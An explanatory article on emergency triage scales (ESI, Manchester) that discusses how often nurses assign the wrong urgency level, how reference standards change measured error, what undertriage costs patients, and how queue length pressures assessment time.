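# Emergency triage under time pressure: how clinicians turn to pattern recognition, and what this means for people who review automated decisions

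## What does a triage nurse decide, and from what information?

Triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments need it because patients don't arrive in order of urgency. A man with a sprained wrist may reach the desk two minutes before a woman having a heart attack, and a first-come, first-served department would treat him first. So a nurse meets each patient near the door, asks a few questions, observes the patient, takes measurements, and assigns a level on a scale that usually has five steps. The level expresses acuity, or how urgent the patient's condition is. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), people in the United States made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, and 94% of the country's emergency departments use the same scale, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI).

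Triage nurses must keep sorting patients when the department is crowded, meaning that it has more patients than its staff and space can handle promptly. Crowding creates throughput pressure, which is pressure to process each patient faster because others are waiting. A common account is that nurses under this pressure stop assessing patients one by one and start recognising familiar types. The account also matters outside hospitals, because people who must approve or reject long queues of automated decisions may be tempted to do the same. To judge it, we need to know what a triage nurse does on a quiet day, and how much the decision depends on recognising types even then.

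### Who decides, and what the level controls

The Emergency Nurses Association, which publishes the ESI, wants triage done by a registered nurse or a clinician with at least equivalent education and scope of practice. That person should have worked in an emergency department for at least a year and completed a triage course (Proehl, 2025, *Triage Qualifications and Competency*). Doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners may also triage once they have trained on the ESI, according to *Emergency Department Triage* (2024), a policy statement that the American College of Emergency Physicians issued jointly with the association.

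Under that statement, triage sets the order in which patients see a treating clinician, the place where they see one, or both. The triage level does not name a disease. *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006), the manual of the British Manchester Triage System, explains why the system was designed to assign a priority instead of a diagnosis. The encounter is too short for an accurate diagnosis, and a diagnosis would not settle the priority anyway, since one patient with a sprained ankle may arrive in severe pain and another in none.

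Some scales set a maximum wait for each level, but the ESI does not. A level 2 patient should go ahead of a level 3 patient, and the triage nurse will usually alert the staff inside at once. When the department is full, though, even level 2 patients sometimes wait.

The association insists that a shortage of beds must not change the level itself. *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) described a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed", which made the nurse think about beds while judging risk. The association removed capacity from the decision in the fifth edition because nurses in crowded departments had been assigning levels according to the space available. It also warns that colleagues may press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient when beds or staff are short. A nurse may raise the level if the patient gets worse in the waiting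 room, but nobody should lower it, or change it at all after a doctor or advanced practitioner has seen the patient.

### One patient, four decision points

In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman walks in and says she has been tired for two days and her chest has felt tight for about an hour. She speaks in full sentences, her skin is warm and dry, and she rates the pain at 5 out of 10. Her vital signs are all normal: a heart rate of 84 beats a minute, a breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute, a blood pressure of 128/78, and an oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen) of 98%.

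The ESI consists of four decision points, A to D, which the nurse takes in order. At point A the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, which would put them at level 1. These interventions include assisted breathing, defibrillation, large volumes of intravenous fluid, control of heavy bleeding and certain emergency drugs. Tests do not count, so the need for an urgent brain scan does not by itself put a patient at level 1. Someone who is unresponsive or has no pulse goes straight to level 1, and treatment begins without waiting for a full set of vital signs. A patient with chest pain is also level 1 if the circulation is failing, for example if the systolic blood pressure is 80 and too little blood is reaching the tissues, but the woman shows no sign of this.

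At point B, the nurse checks whether the patient is at high risk. Level 2 is for patients who are likely to deteriorate, have symptoms that suggest a time-critical condition, are newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or are in severe pain or distress. The association's examples include signs of a stroke, fever in a patient on chemotherapy, and active chest pain that may be due to acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which the heart muscle suddenly receives too little blood. The nurse must consider level 2 for a patient with a pain score of 7 or more, but doesn't have to assign it. A patient who reports 10 out of 10 for an injured limb can have ice and painkillers and wait, provided that nerves and blood vessels are intact, while a patient with the same score from a kidney stone goes to level 2.

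If the answer at both points is no, the nurse treats the patient as stable and moves to point C. There the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. The nurse counts kinds of resource, not individual tests. A blood count and a urine test are both laboratory work, so they count as one resource, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, splints and the physical examination don't count as resources. The woman with the tight chest will need at least blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which would put her at level 3.

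Point D is a check on that result. The nurse should consider raising the level to 2 if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%. The limits for children are higher; for an infant between one month and a year, the heart rate limit is 180. Crossing a limit does not raise the level automatically. In one of the association's practice cases, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal. In another, a 72-year-old with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite moves up to level 2. Her lung disease could explain her fast breathing and low oxygen, but so could a spreading infection, and the steroids she takes may be reducing her body's response to it.

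### Where the judgement sits

The woman's vital signs are normal, so point D will not change her triage level. The nurse assigns her level 2 if she finds the chest pain suspicious at point B and level 3 if she does not, and a mistake in that judgment will not be corrected at any later step.

The written criteria also help least at point B, where the association cites research that puts nurses' accuracy at about 43%. An ECG within 10 minutes can help, and an abnormal result puts the patient at level 2, but the association gives no rule for a normal result. It warns that people with heart trouble may have fatigue, nausea or weakness instead of the classic pain, and it asks nurses to pay close attention to women. On that advice, the two days of tiredness should count in favour of level 2, but a nurse could just as easily attribute the tiredness to a virus or a tiring week.

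Sending everyone with chest pain to level 2 would remove the judgement but delay other patients. Only about 10% of emergency patients with chest pain turn out to have acute coronary syndrome, according to *Evaluation of the Manchester triage system for patients with acute coronary syndrome*. Some of the remaining 90% have other dangerous conditions, but many could have waited.

In practice, departments differ widely in the urgency they assign to the same complaint. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared 696,518 emergency visits in the Netherlands under three triage scales. Nurses using the ESI placed 91.6% of 22,094 chest-pain patients in the "urgent" category, which corresponds to level 3, and 7.3% in the category above it. Nurses using the Manchester system placed 53.3% of 21,252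 chest-pain patients in "urgent" and 34.5% in the category above. All the ESI figures came from a single hospital with two sites, where nurses used an earlier edition of the scale, so local habit or a different mix of patients may explain part of the gap. Nurses at that hospital evidently did not assign level 2 for chest pain alone.

### The Manchester alternative

The Manchester Triage System, one of the most common in Europe, starts from the patient's complaint. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 52 flowcharts, each for a presenting problem such as headache or shortness of breath. The nurse picks the chart that fits best and reads down a list of signs and symptoms, starting with the most urgent. The first one the patient has sets the urgency level, so the nurse assigns a low level only after ruling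 out everything above it. Some signs, such as heavy bleeding and reduced consciousness, recur across charts and always lead to the same level.

Each level has a maximum wait for first contact with a doctor. In the British version, the limits are 0 minutes for "immediate", 10 for "very urgent", 60 for "urgent", 120 for "standard" and 240 for "non-urgent". Mackway-Jones and colleagues admit that departments set the times locally and that politics influences them as much as medicine does, particularly at the lower levels.

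A nurse using the Manchester system answers narrower questions and doesn't predict which resources the patient will need, but some of these questions still require judgement. On the chest-pain chart, severe pain or a history that suggests a cardiac cause leads to one of the top two levels, so the nurse has to decide whether this woman's history suggests a cardiac cause. If the woman mentions her tiredness first, the nurse might start from the chart for generally unwell adults instead. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* notes that the nurse can also overrule the level that the chart produces.

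### Two ways of reaching a level

A nurse can settle these open questions through case-by-case assessment, which means gathering and weighing the facts of the case before deciding. For the woman at the desk, the nurse would ask when the tightness began, whether it spreads to her arm or jaw, what she was doing when it started and what medicines she takes. The nurse would then look at an ECG before choosing between levels 2 and 3.

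The other way is pattern recognition, in which the nurse decides because a case resembles a familiar type. A nurse who has seen hundreds of heart attacks may recognise one in a grey, sweating man with a fist against his chest, without asking any more questions. The same nurse may look at a tired, worried woman of 52 with normal readings and conclude that she is anxious. Mackway-Jones and colleagues regard pattern recognition as the strategy clinicians use most, and as particularly important in triage, where they must decide quickly from limited information.

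Neither scale separates pattern recognition from deliberate assessment. At point C of the ESI, the nurse has to anticipate what patients with similar presentations typically need, which requires pattern recognition. At point A, the Emergency Nurses Association recommends a quick look at the patient's appearance, breathing, pulse and skin, which may be enough to spot someone who is about to collapse. For patients who are not in such obvious danger, it sets a minimum of a history of the present illness, a brief focused assessment and a full set of vital signs, because without these the nurse risks rating the patient's urgency too low. How much of that minimum nurses complete when the queue is long is an empirical question. Nurses combine pattern recognition and deliberate assessment on quiet days too, so if crowding does push them towards pattern recognition, it changes how much they rely on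 each.

Even a complete triage assessment is deliberately limited. The American College of Emergency Physicians wants triage nurses to ask only questions that bear on the patient's priority and to leave routine screening until later, because every extra question delays the next person in line.

### Wrong levels, thresholds and discrimination

Undertriage is assigning a less urgent level than the patient needs, and overtriage is assigning a more urgent one. Mistriage means either error. If the woman is having a heart attack and the nurse puts her at level 3, she waits while heart muscle dies. The harm from overtriage is less visible. It takes up beds and staff time, so patients who need them wait longer.

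The outcome of a visit does not always show which triage level the patient needed. A diabetic who arrives unconscious from low blood sugar may walk out the same day, and level 1 was still correct. Anyone who measures mistriage therefore has to choose a reference standard, a measure of true urgency to compare with the assigned level. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* compares the nurse's level on arrival with the level a physician gives at the end of the visit. Zachariasse and colleagues built their standard from vital signs, treatment in the department and where the patient went next.

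Even with a perfect reference standard, a single error count can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are urgent. Nurse 1 flags 70 of the urgent patients and 90 of the 900 others. After a warning about missed heart attacks, the same nurse flags 85 of the urgent patients and 180 of the others. Nurse 2 flags 70 of the urgent patients and 180 of the others.

| | Urgent patients flagged (of 100) | Urgent patients missed | Other patients flagged (of 900) | Diagnostic odds ratio |
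|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1, before the warning | 70 | 30 | 90 (10%) | 21.0 |
| Nurse 1, after the warning | 85 | 15 | 180 (20%) | 22.7 |
| Nurse 2 | 70 | 30 | 180 (20%) | 9.3 |

After the warning, Nurse 1 misses half as many urgent patients but raises 90 more false alarms, six for each additional urgent patient found. The main change is in Nurse 1's threshold, which is how much evidence of danger a decision-maker requires before calling a case urgent. Nurse 1 now requires less evidence, and so calls more patients urgent, both correctly and incorrectly.

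Nurse 2 raises as many false alarms as Nurse 1 does after the warning, yet finds no more urgent patients than Nurse 1 did before it. Nurse 2 is weaker at discrimination, the ability to tell urgent cases from the rest wherever the threshold is set. The last column measures discrimination with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that the nurse flags an urgent patient divided by the odds that the nurse flags one of the others. For Nurse 1 before the warning, it is (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (90 ÷ 810), or 21. It hardly changes when Nurse 1 lowers the threshold, and it is less than half as high for Nurse 2.

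Counting only undertriage can be misleading. It would make Nurse 2 look as good as Nurse 1 was before the warning, since each missed 30 patients, and it would suggest that the warning made Nurse 1 a better judge of patients. Both undertriage and overtriage counts are also needed to understand the effect of crowding. If nurses miss more urgent patients on busy days, they may have raised their threshold, in which case overtriage should fall at the same time, or they may have become worse at telling patients apart.

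The right threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does and on how many beds are free. *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients*, on triage after mass-casualty incidents, gives the usual reason for setting it low, which is that missing a critically ill patient does more harm than a false alarm. But after the warning, Nurse 1 flags 265 patients instead of 160, and a department with few free beds cannot put all of them first.

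Emergency departments usually differ in more than one respect. Zachariasse and colleagues found that Manchester triage flagged 47% of the truly urgent adults at a university hospital in Rotterdam and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest. At a hospital in Lisbon, the figures were 87% and 16%. A lower threshold in Lisbon may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the odds ratio was also higher there (35.3 against 13.5). The Lisbon nurses were not necessarily better judges, either. Their hospital saw many more people with minor complaints, who may be easier to tell from the gravely ill. It also had no data on emergency surgery, one of the markers of urgency in the reference standard.

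## How often is the triage level wrong?

The triage level is wrong in about one visit out of three, according to what Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) believe is the largest evaluation of the ESI. Their study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, covered 5,315,176 visits by adults to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. The departments belong to Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also insures most of the patients it treats, so its electronic records cover both the visit and the patient's medical history. The level the nurse assigned differed from the level the researchers derived from the record in 32.2% of visits. Overtriage accounted for 28.9% of all visits and undertriage for 3.3%.

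On those figures, nurses seem to err heavily on the side of caution, but that conclusion depends on how the researchers decided which level was right.

### The Kaiser rule

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses listed treatments and events that mark a patient as seriously ill. At the top they put life-saving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, giving a transfusion, or moving the patient to intensive care, an operating theatre or a catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked heart arteries. Death in the department also counted. Next came the same interventions later in the visit, additional critical drugs, and breathing support through a mask. Together these make up the critical interventions. The rest of the list was lesser interventions.

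A computer then checked each patient's triage level against these interventions and the number of types of resources the department had used.

| Level assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two kinds of resource and no critical intervention |
| 2 | a life-saving intervention within an hour | fewer than two kinds of resource |
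| 3 | any critical intervention | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | two or more kinds of resource, a hospital admission or any listed intervention | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, a hospital admission or any listed intervention | (not possible) |

To test the rule, pairs of the same clinicians read 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the computer's result, and they agreed with it 96% of the time. But they were also judging with hindsight. The comparison assumes that the nurse knew exactly which resources and critical care the patient would need, which no nurse knows at triage.

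Suppose the nurse assigns the woman with the tight chest to level 3, expecting an ECG and blood tests, but the doctor orders only the ECG. She has used one kind of resource, so she counts as overtriaged, although the nurse's forecast was sensible. If a more cautious doctor had ordered the blood tests too, level 3 would have been correct. Such differences between doctors aren't rare. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in how many resources they used and how many patients they admitted. So 32.2% is the share of visits in which the nurse's forecast didn't match the outcome, and in some of those visits the nurse applied the scale correctly.

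Many of the disagreements were also small. The researchers separately counted the errors they considered meaningful. They classed 373,958 visits (7.0%) as meaningful overtriage, where a patient was assigned level 2 or 3 but used no resources before going home. They classed 57,794 visits (1.1%) as meaningful undertriage, mainly where a patient was assigned level 3 or 4 but needed a critical intervention. Together these errors account for about 8% of visits, a quarter of the headline figure.

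### Why 3.3% undertriage can hide a third of the critical patients

Of the patients who had a critical intervention, the nurses placed only 65.9% at level 1 or 2, even though their undertriage rate was just 3.3%, or 1.1% on the stricter count. The 65.9% is the sensitivity of triage, the share of truly urgent patients whom nurses flag as urgent. The 34.1% they missed included people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs, whom they had placed at level 4, and people in septic shock (a collapse of the circulation caused by infection), whom they had placed at level 3.

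Both findings are true because critical illness is rare. Sensitivity is a percentage of critical patients, while the undertriage rate is a percentage of everyone who came through the door. The published figures imply that about 31 of every 1,000 visits involved a critical intervention, and that nurses sorted those 1,000 visits roughly like this:

| | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
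| Had a critical intervention | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Had none | 161 | 808 | 969 |

The 11 missed patients are a third of the critical patients but only 1.1% of all patients. A department that put every patient at level 3 would miss all 31 critical patients, yet its undertriage rate under the Kaiser rule would be 3.1%, slightly better than the real nurses' rate. Most of the nurses' undertriages were patients at levels 4 and 5 who needed more tests or treatment than expected but were not critically ill, and a department that never used those levels would avoid all such errors.

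The table also shows that nurses placed about eight other patients at level 1 or 2 for each of the 20 critical patients they placed there. Many of these others will have had good reason to be there, such as suspicious chest pain. The diagnostic odds ratio is 9.7, close to that of the weaker nurse in the previous section's invented example.

Nurses did better with the sickest patients. About 28,400 people needed a life-saving intervention within an hour, and nurses assigned 39.1% of them to level 1 and 46.8% to level 2. Sax and colleagues count everyone below level 1 as undertriaged, a rate of 60.9%. But patients at level 2 are still near the front of the queue, and the 4,014 people (14.1%) at level 3 or lower were in much more danger from waiting.

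The other missed patients were a mixed group. In roughly a fifth of the meaningful undertriages, a level 3 patient received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. About half of these patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest that assigning them to level 2 might have led staff to order food or check glucose sooner, which implies that some got worse while they waited. They say their measure cannot fully distinguish patients the nurse misjudged from those who deteriorated unexpectedly afterwards.

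At the other end of the scale, nurses assigned level 4 or 5 to only 50.0% of the patients who used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no critical intervention. They assigned 61.4% of all visits to level 3. A nurse who is unsure can always choose this middle level, and most patients there will count as correctly triaged, but putting so many patients in one level does little to rank them by urgency.

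Nurses undertriaged some groups more often than others. Before adjustment, the rates were 4.0% for Black patients and 3.1% for White patients. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for vital signs, medical history and other differences, the risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 41.0% higher for Black men than for White women. The risk was also higher for men, people from poorer neighbourhoods, people with many chronic illnesses and people who had recently been in intensive care. Possible reasons are covered later, in the discussion of patients whom shortcuts miss.

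Undertriage rates also varied among the 21 departments, with the highest three times the lowest. Both kinds of error were more common outside office hours. The study did not measure crowding, so neither pattern shows how pressure affects accuracy.

### Children

*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), by the same research group, covers 1,016,816 visits by children to the same 21 departments over the same years. Nurses assigned the correct level in only 34.1% of visits. They overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%, each about twice the adult rate. The researchers described the ESI's sensitivity for critically ill children as poor, according to MDedge's *How Common Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*.

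The paediatric study also used a separate measure of mistriage for each ESI level, so its figure of one-third correct triage depends on those measures and doesn't directly show how often nurses are right about children. If those measures count resources as the adult rule does, a feverish toddler at level 3 who sees a doctor, takes a dose of medicine by mouth and goes home has used no resources and counts as overtriaged. Under such a rule, overtriage rises as doctors treat more children without tests. Undertriage is harder to attribute to the measures. It was more common in children aged six and over, boys, children with other illnesses and those who came by ambulance. It was also more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic children than among White children.

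Triage has a different weakness in mental health visits. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of Pediatric Mental Health Conditions with ESI* summarises a 2026 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which nurses placed 83.5% of children with behavioural health problems at level 2, and 57% of the visits counted as overtriage. When five in six children share a level, staff can't use it to decide which of them to see first.

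### Other studies, other standards

Sax and colleagues report that earlier studies of the ESI found mistriage in 12% to 45% of visits. Some of that spread must come from real differences between nurses, patients and hospitals, but much of it comes from differences in the reference standard the studies used.

*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, the Brazilian study that takes the doctor's final level as the right one, found that the nurse's level was wrong in 16,426 of 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre. That is 17%, about half the Kaiser rate. The researchers merged the five levels into three tiers (1 and 2, 3, and 4 and 5), so a confusion between levels 4 and 5 did not count as an error. The mix of errors also differed. From the published percentages, undertriage comes to roughly 9% of visits and overtriage to 8%, while Kaiser had almost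 nine overtriages for every undertriage. Nurses in Porto Alegre may have had a higher threshold for calling a patient urgent, or the doctors may equally have judged patients more urgent than a count of tests would suggest.

The choice of method can reverse a finding about who is at risk. Among level 3 patients in Porto Alegre, those aged 70 and over had 50% higher odds of undertriage than those under 30. At Kaiser, patients aged 80 and over had a 34% lower risk than those under 30. The Kaiser analysis adjusted for chronic illness, which is more common in older patients, and the Porto Alegre analysis did not. The Kaiser analysis also compared patients across all triage levels, while the Porto Alegre analysis compared patients assigned to the same level.

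Measured overtriage can be very high when researchers use a rare event as the standard for urgency. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and counted as urgent only those who went on to a coronary or intensive care unit. By that standard, the ESI produced 65.5% overtriage and 1.3% undertriage. The study is too small to carry much weight as an estimate of error, but it shows how the choice of standard can raise overtriage, since patients whom staff treated promptly and sent to an ordinary ward were counted as not needing an urgent level.

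Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems. The standard for judging triage was hospital admission in 47 studies, time spent in the department in 27, intensive care admission in 13, death in the department in 12 and expert opinion in 9, and many studies used more than one. For adults who went to intensive care, sensitivity ranged from 58% to 88%, and for children from 71% to 93%. The reviewers chose not to calculate an average because the studies differed so much. They could not say that the ESI, the Manchester system or the Canadian scale was better than the others.

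Two-thirds of the 66 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and three-quarters were single-centre studies. The reviewers found no clear link between a department's yearly number of patients and the accuracy of its triage. This is weak evidence about crowding, because a large department with enough staff may be less crowded than an understaffed small one.

*A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using ten years of data from one hospital. It covers 355,135 patients aged 16 and over who came to the university hospital in Bonn between 2014 and 2023. The study uses a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). For intensive care, this is the probability that the nurse gave a randomly chosen patient who went to intensive care a more urgent level than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with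 ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The yearly AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 for intensive care admission, and between 0.72 and 0.76 for any hospital admission. The lower values for any admission make sense, since many people need a hospital bed but don't need it quickly.

An AUC measures how well the nurses ranked patients, regardless of where they set the threshold for each level. If every nurse in Bonn had rated every patient one level too low, with a sixth level added for those already at the bottom, undertriage would have risen sharply but the AUC would have stayed the same. The study therefore can't show how many patients waited too long. It does show that the nurses ranked patients fairly well. Gräff and colleagues conclude that the rankings were remarkably stable, and they credit this partly to audits two or three times a year.

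The AUC for intensive care did fall slightly, from 0.858 in 2014 to 0.831 in 2023, and the confidence intervals for those two years do not overlap. The number of patients rose by 30% over the same period, but the patient population also grew older and a larger share went to intensive care, so a heavier workload is only one of several possible explanations for the decline.

### The same patient under four standards

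Three invented patients show how the verdict on the same nurse's decision about the same patient can change. The woman with the tight chest goes to level 2, has a normal ECG and normal blood tests, and goes home. A man with a kidney stone and pain of 10 out of 10 goes to level 3, waits two hours, then has a urine test, a scan and an intravenous painkiller before going home. Another man, with crushing chest pain, goes to level 2. He is in the catheter laboratory 40 minutes after arriving, spends a night in intensive care, and survives.

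In the second and third columns, levels 1 and 2 count as urgent, as is usual. The last column is based on a hypothetical experienced triage nurse who watches the encounter and applies the ESI to what is visible at the time.

| Patient and assigned level | Kaiser rule | Intensive care admission | Death in the department | Expert at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight chest, level 2 | correct | overtriage | overtriage | correct |
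| Kidney stone, level 3 | correct | correct | correct | undertriage |
| Heart attack, level 2 | undertriage | correct | overtriage | correct |

The man with the kidney stone is the most troubling of the three cases, because he should not have waited and only the expert's verdict shows it. Level 3 would also have been correct for the woman under the Kaiser rule, because she used two kinds of resource and had no critical intervention, so the rule cannot settle the choice between levels 2 and 3 that made her case difficult. The nurse followed the ESI's advice on active chest pain for the man with the heart attack, but the decision is an error under the Kaiser rule because his treatment began so soon.

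Death is a poor standard for judging triage levels. Zachariasse and colleagues found that on average only 0.2% of adults died in the department, too few for a useful comparison. Some patients who die also did not need urgent care. Gräff and colleagues describe patients at the two least urgent Manchester levels who died and who had all been at the end of life, for example with terminal HIV, and they consider the low level entirely correct. Such deaths could distort the Dutch comparison of three triage scales, which reported in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category of 12.4% under the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 0.8% under the ESI. Van Wegen and colleagues took these figures as a sign that the ESI carried less risk of undertriage, according to Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*. That conclusion is safe only if the three groups contained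 similar numbers of dying patients who had come for comfort.

Any standard that relies on later care has a further problem, because the triage level influences that care. A patient at level 3 may have blood tests partly because level 3 patients usually do, and the tests then make level 3 look correct. A patient at level 2 may get antibiotics early enough to stay out of intensive care, and then looks overtriaged.

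Expert judgement avoids some of these problems but has others. In *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, the plan for a study in seven Swiss emergency departments, Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of both outcomes and expert judgement. Outcomes such as death and intensive care admission overlook people who should not wait even though their lives are not in danger, and they too give the example of kidney stone pain. Experts usually work from records afterwards, may use information from the whole visit, and agree with one another to varying degrees. Written test cases are no better, because someone has already selected the relevant facts, which a real triage nurse has to find.

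To address this, nurses or doctors with at least five years of emergency triage experience will watch routine triage and record the correct level on the spot, along with the reason for any error. They will all be trained to use the same evaluation instrument. The researchers will also record how full the department was. To calculate the sample size, they assumed that 20% of patients would be undertriaged, which is six times the Kaiser figure and suggests how unsettled the question is. They planned to recruit patients from October 2026 to June 2027 and expect final results in 2029.

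This design should catch the man with the kidney stone. But it still relies on the opinion of observers, however well trained, and nurses may take more care when an expert is beside them. An observer can also make the same mistake as the nurse. If both take a woman's fatigue for a virus, they will agree on level 3, and their error will become clear only when she later has a heart attack. The planned 30-day follow-up, which will record deaths and intensive care admissions, is therefore as important as the observation.

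### What undertriage costs the patient

A wrong triage level harms a patient only if it changes their care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined 5,929 adults from the same Kaiser departments who had one of three dangerous conditions. There were 915 patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), 480 with an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), and 4,534 with an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (a heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern). The researchers applied the Kaiser rule and compared the time from arrival to key orders, adjusting for differences between patients.

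| Condition and step | Correct level (minutes) | Undertriaged (minutes) | Difference (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage: head scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage: blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 | 33.3 |
| Aortic dissection: chest scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 |
| Aortic dissection: beta-blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
| Aortic dissection: total time in the department | 295 | 359 | 64 |

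The extra hour for aortic dissection is the most worrying result, because it delays transfer or admission for definitive treatment. Sax and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mortality was 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms began when the tear was close to the heart. The consequences for subarachnoid haemorrhage are less clear, because a 2.4-minute delay in ordering a scan may make no practical difference and there is limited evidence on how much lowering blood pressure early helps. Only about half of these patients had an order for a blood pressure drug. The study did not track whether more of the undertriaged patients died.

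Nurses placed 731 of the heart attack patients (16.1%) at level 3, but Sax and colleagues found no significant delay in ordering their tests. The time to ordering an ECG, or a blood test for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), differed by less than a minute between the two groups. Every department in the study let triage nurses start an ECG under a standing protocol, and the typical patient had one ordered within five minutes, whatever the level. The researchers conclude that the rapid ECG made up for the wrong level.

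That explanation is plausible, but the Kaiser rule makes it hard to test. A heart attack patient at level 2 who reached the catheter laboratory within an hour counted as undertriaged, while one who took longer could count as correctly triaged. The undertriaged group therefore included some of the patients whom staff had treated fastest, which would shrink or hide any delay among the rest. Sax and colleagues recognised the problem and left total time in the department out of the heart attack comparison, but the times to ECG and troponin orders may be distorted too. The rule could also affect the results for the other two conditions, since it treats a transfer to intensive care or surgery within an hour the same way. If so, the delays for patients whom nurses really overlooked are longer than the table shows.

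The three conditions also differ in how easily a nurse can recognise them. Chest pain was among the main complaints of 78.7% of the heart attack patients. Only 47.9% of those with an aortic dissection complained of chest pain, and only 45.8% of those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage complained of a headache. Nurses placed 30.4% of the dissections and 39.2% of the haemorrhages at level 3. Neither condition has a quick test comparable to the ECG, and according to the study, assigning everyone who might have either condition to level 2 would overwhelm the department. Much therefore depends on what the nurse notices and asks in the first few minutes.

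## What changes in the assessment when the queue grows?

When a triage nurse spends less time on each patient, everyone further back in the line waits less, and their wait falls by much more than the time cut from each assessment. Suppose a nurse works alone and 10 patients an hour arrive at random. If assessments average 5 minutes, patients wait an average of 25 minutes for the nurse. If assessments average 4 minutes, the average wait is 8 minutes.

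### Why one minute matters so much

These figures come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In the simplest kind of queue, the average wait is

wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of patients who arrive in an hour and μ is the number the nurse could assess in an hour without a pause. At 5 minutes each, μ is 12, so the wait is 10 ÷ (12 × 2) = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes. At 4 minutes each, μ is 15, and the wait is 10 ÷ (15 × 5) = 0.133 hours, or 8 minutes. Most of the difference comes from μ − λ, the nurse's spare capacity. A line that has built up can shrink only as fast as the nurse gains on new arrivals, and cutting one minute raises that margin from 2 patients an hour to 5.

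| Average assessment | Wait with 8 arrivals an hour | Wait with 10 arrivals an hour | Wait with 11 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 24 minutes | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The formula holds when one nurse sees patients in order of arrival, nobody leaves before being assessed, patients arrive independently at a steady average rate, and assessment times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. No emergency department fully meets these conditions. The result is also a long-run average. With a nurse this close to full capacity, it would take many hours to reach that average, and the rush may be over by then.

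Real assessments seem to vary less than that. *Impact of Patients, Nurses, and Workload* (Fournier, Taffe and colleagues, 2026) studied adults in pain at a Swiss university hospital. The median triage took 5 minutes, and the middle half took between 4 and 8. An exponential distribution with the same median would spread the middle half from about 2 minutes to 10. Queues are shorter when assessment times vary less. If every assessment took the same time, the waits in the example would halve to 12.5 and 4 minutes, so cutting one minute from each assessment would still save each patient more than eight minutes of waiting.

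The formula also requires the nurse to work at the same speed however long the line is. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) found that treatment time at a large American teaching hospital varied with the number of people waiting. Among patients who arrived between 3 pm and 11 pm, the average rose from about 3.2 hours to 3.9 as the waiting room filled, then fell to 3.3 when it was fullest. Individual tasks took longer because staff were handling more patients at once, but triage nurses also ordered more tests before the patient saw a doctor, with the expected number per patient rising from 0.3 to 0.9. *Early Task Initiation and Other Load-Adaptive Mechanisms in the Emergency Department* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2017), which covers more than 140,000 visits, found that nurses spent less time with their patients when the queue was long. This is some measured evidence of hurrying, although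 it does not show what the nurses left out.

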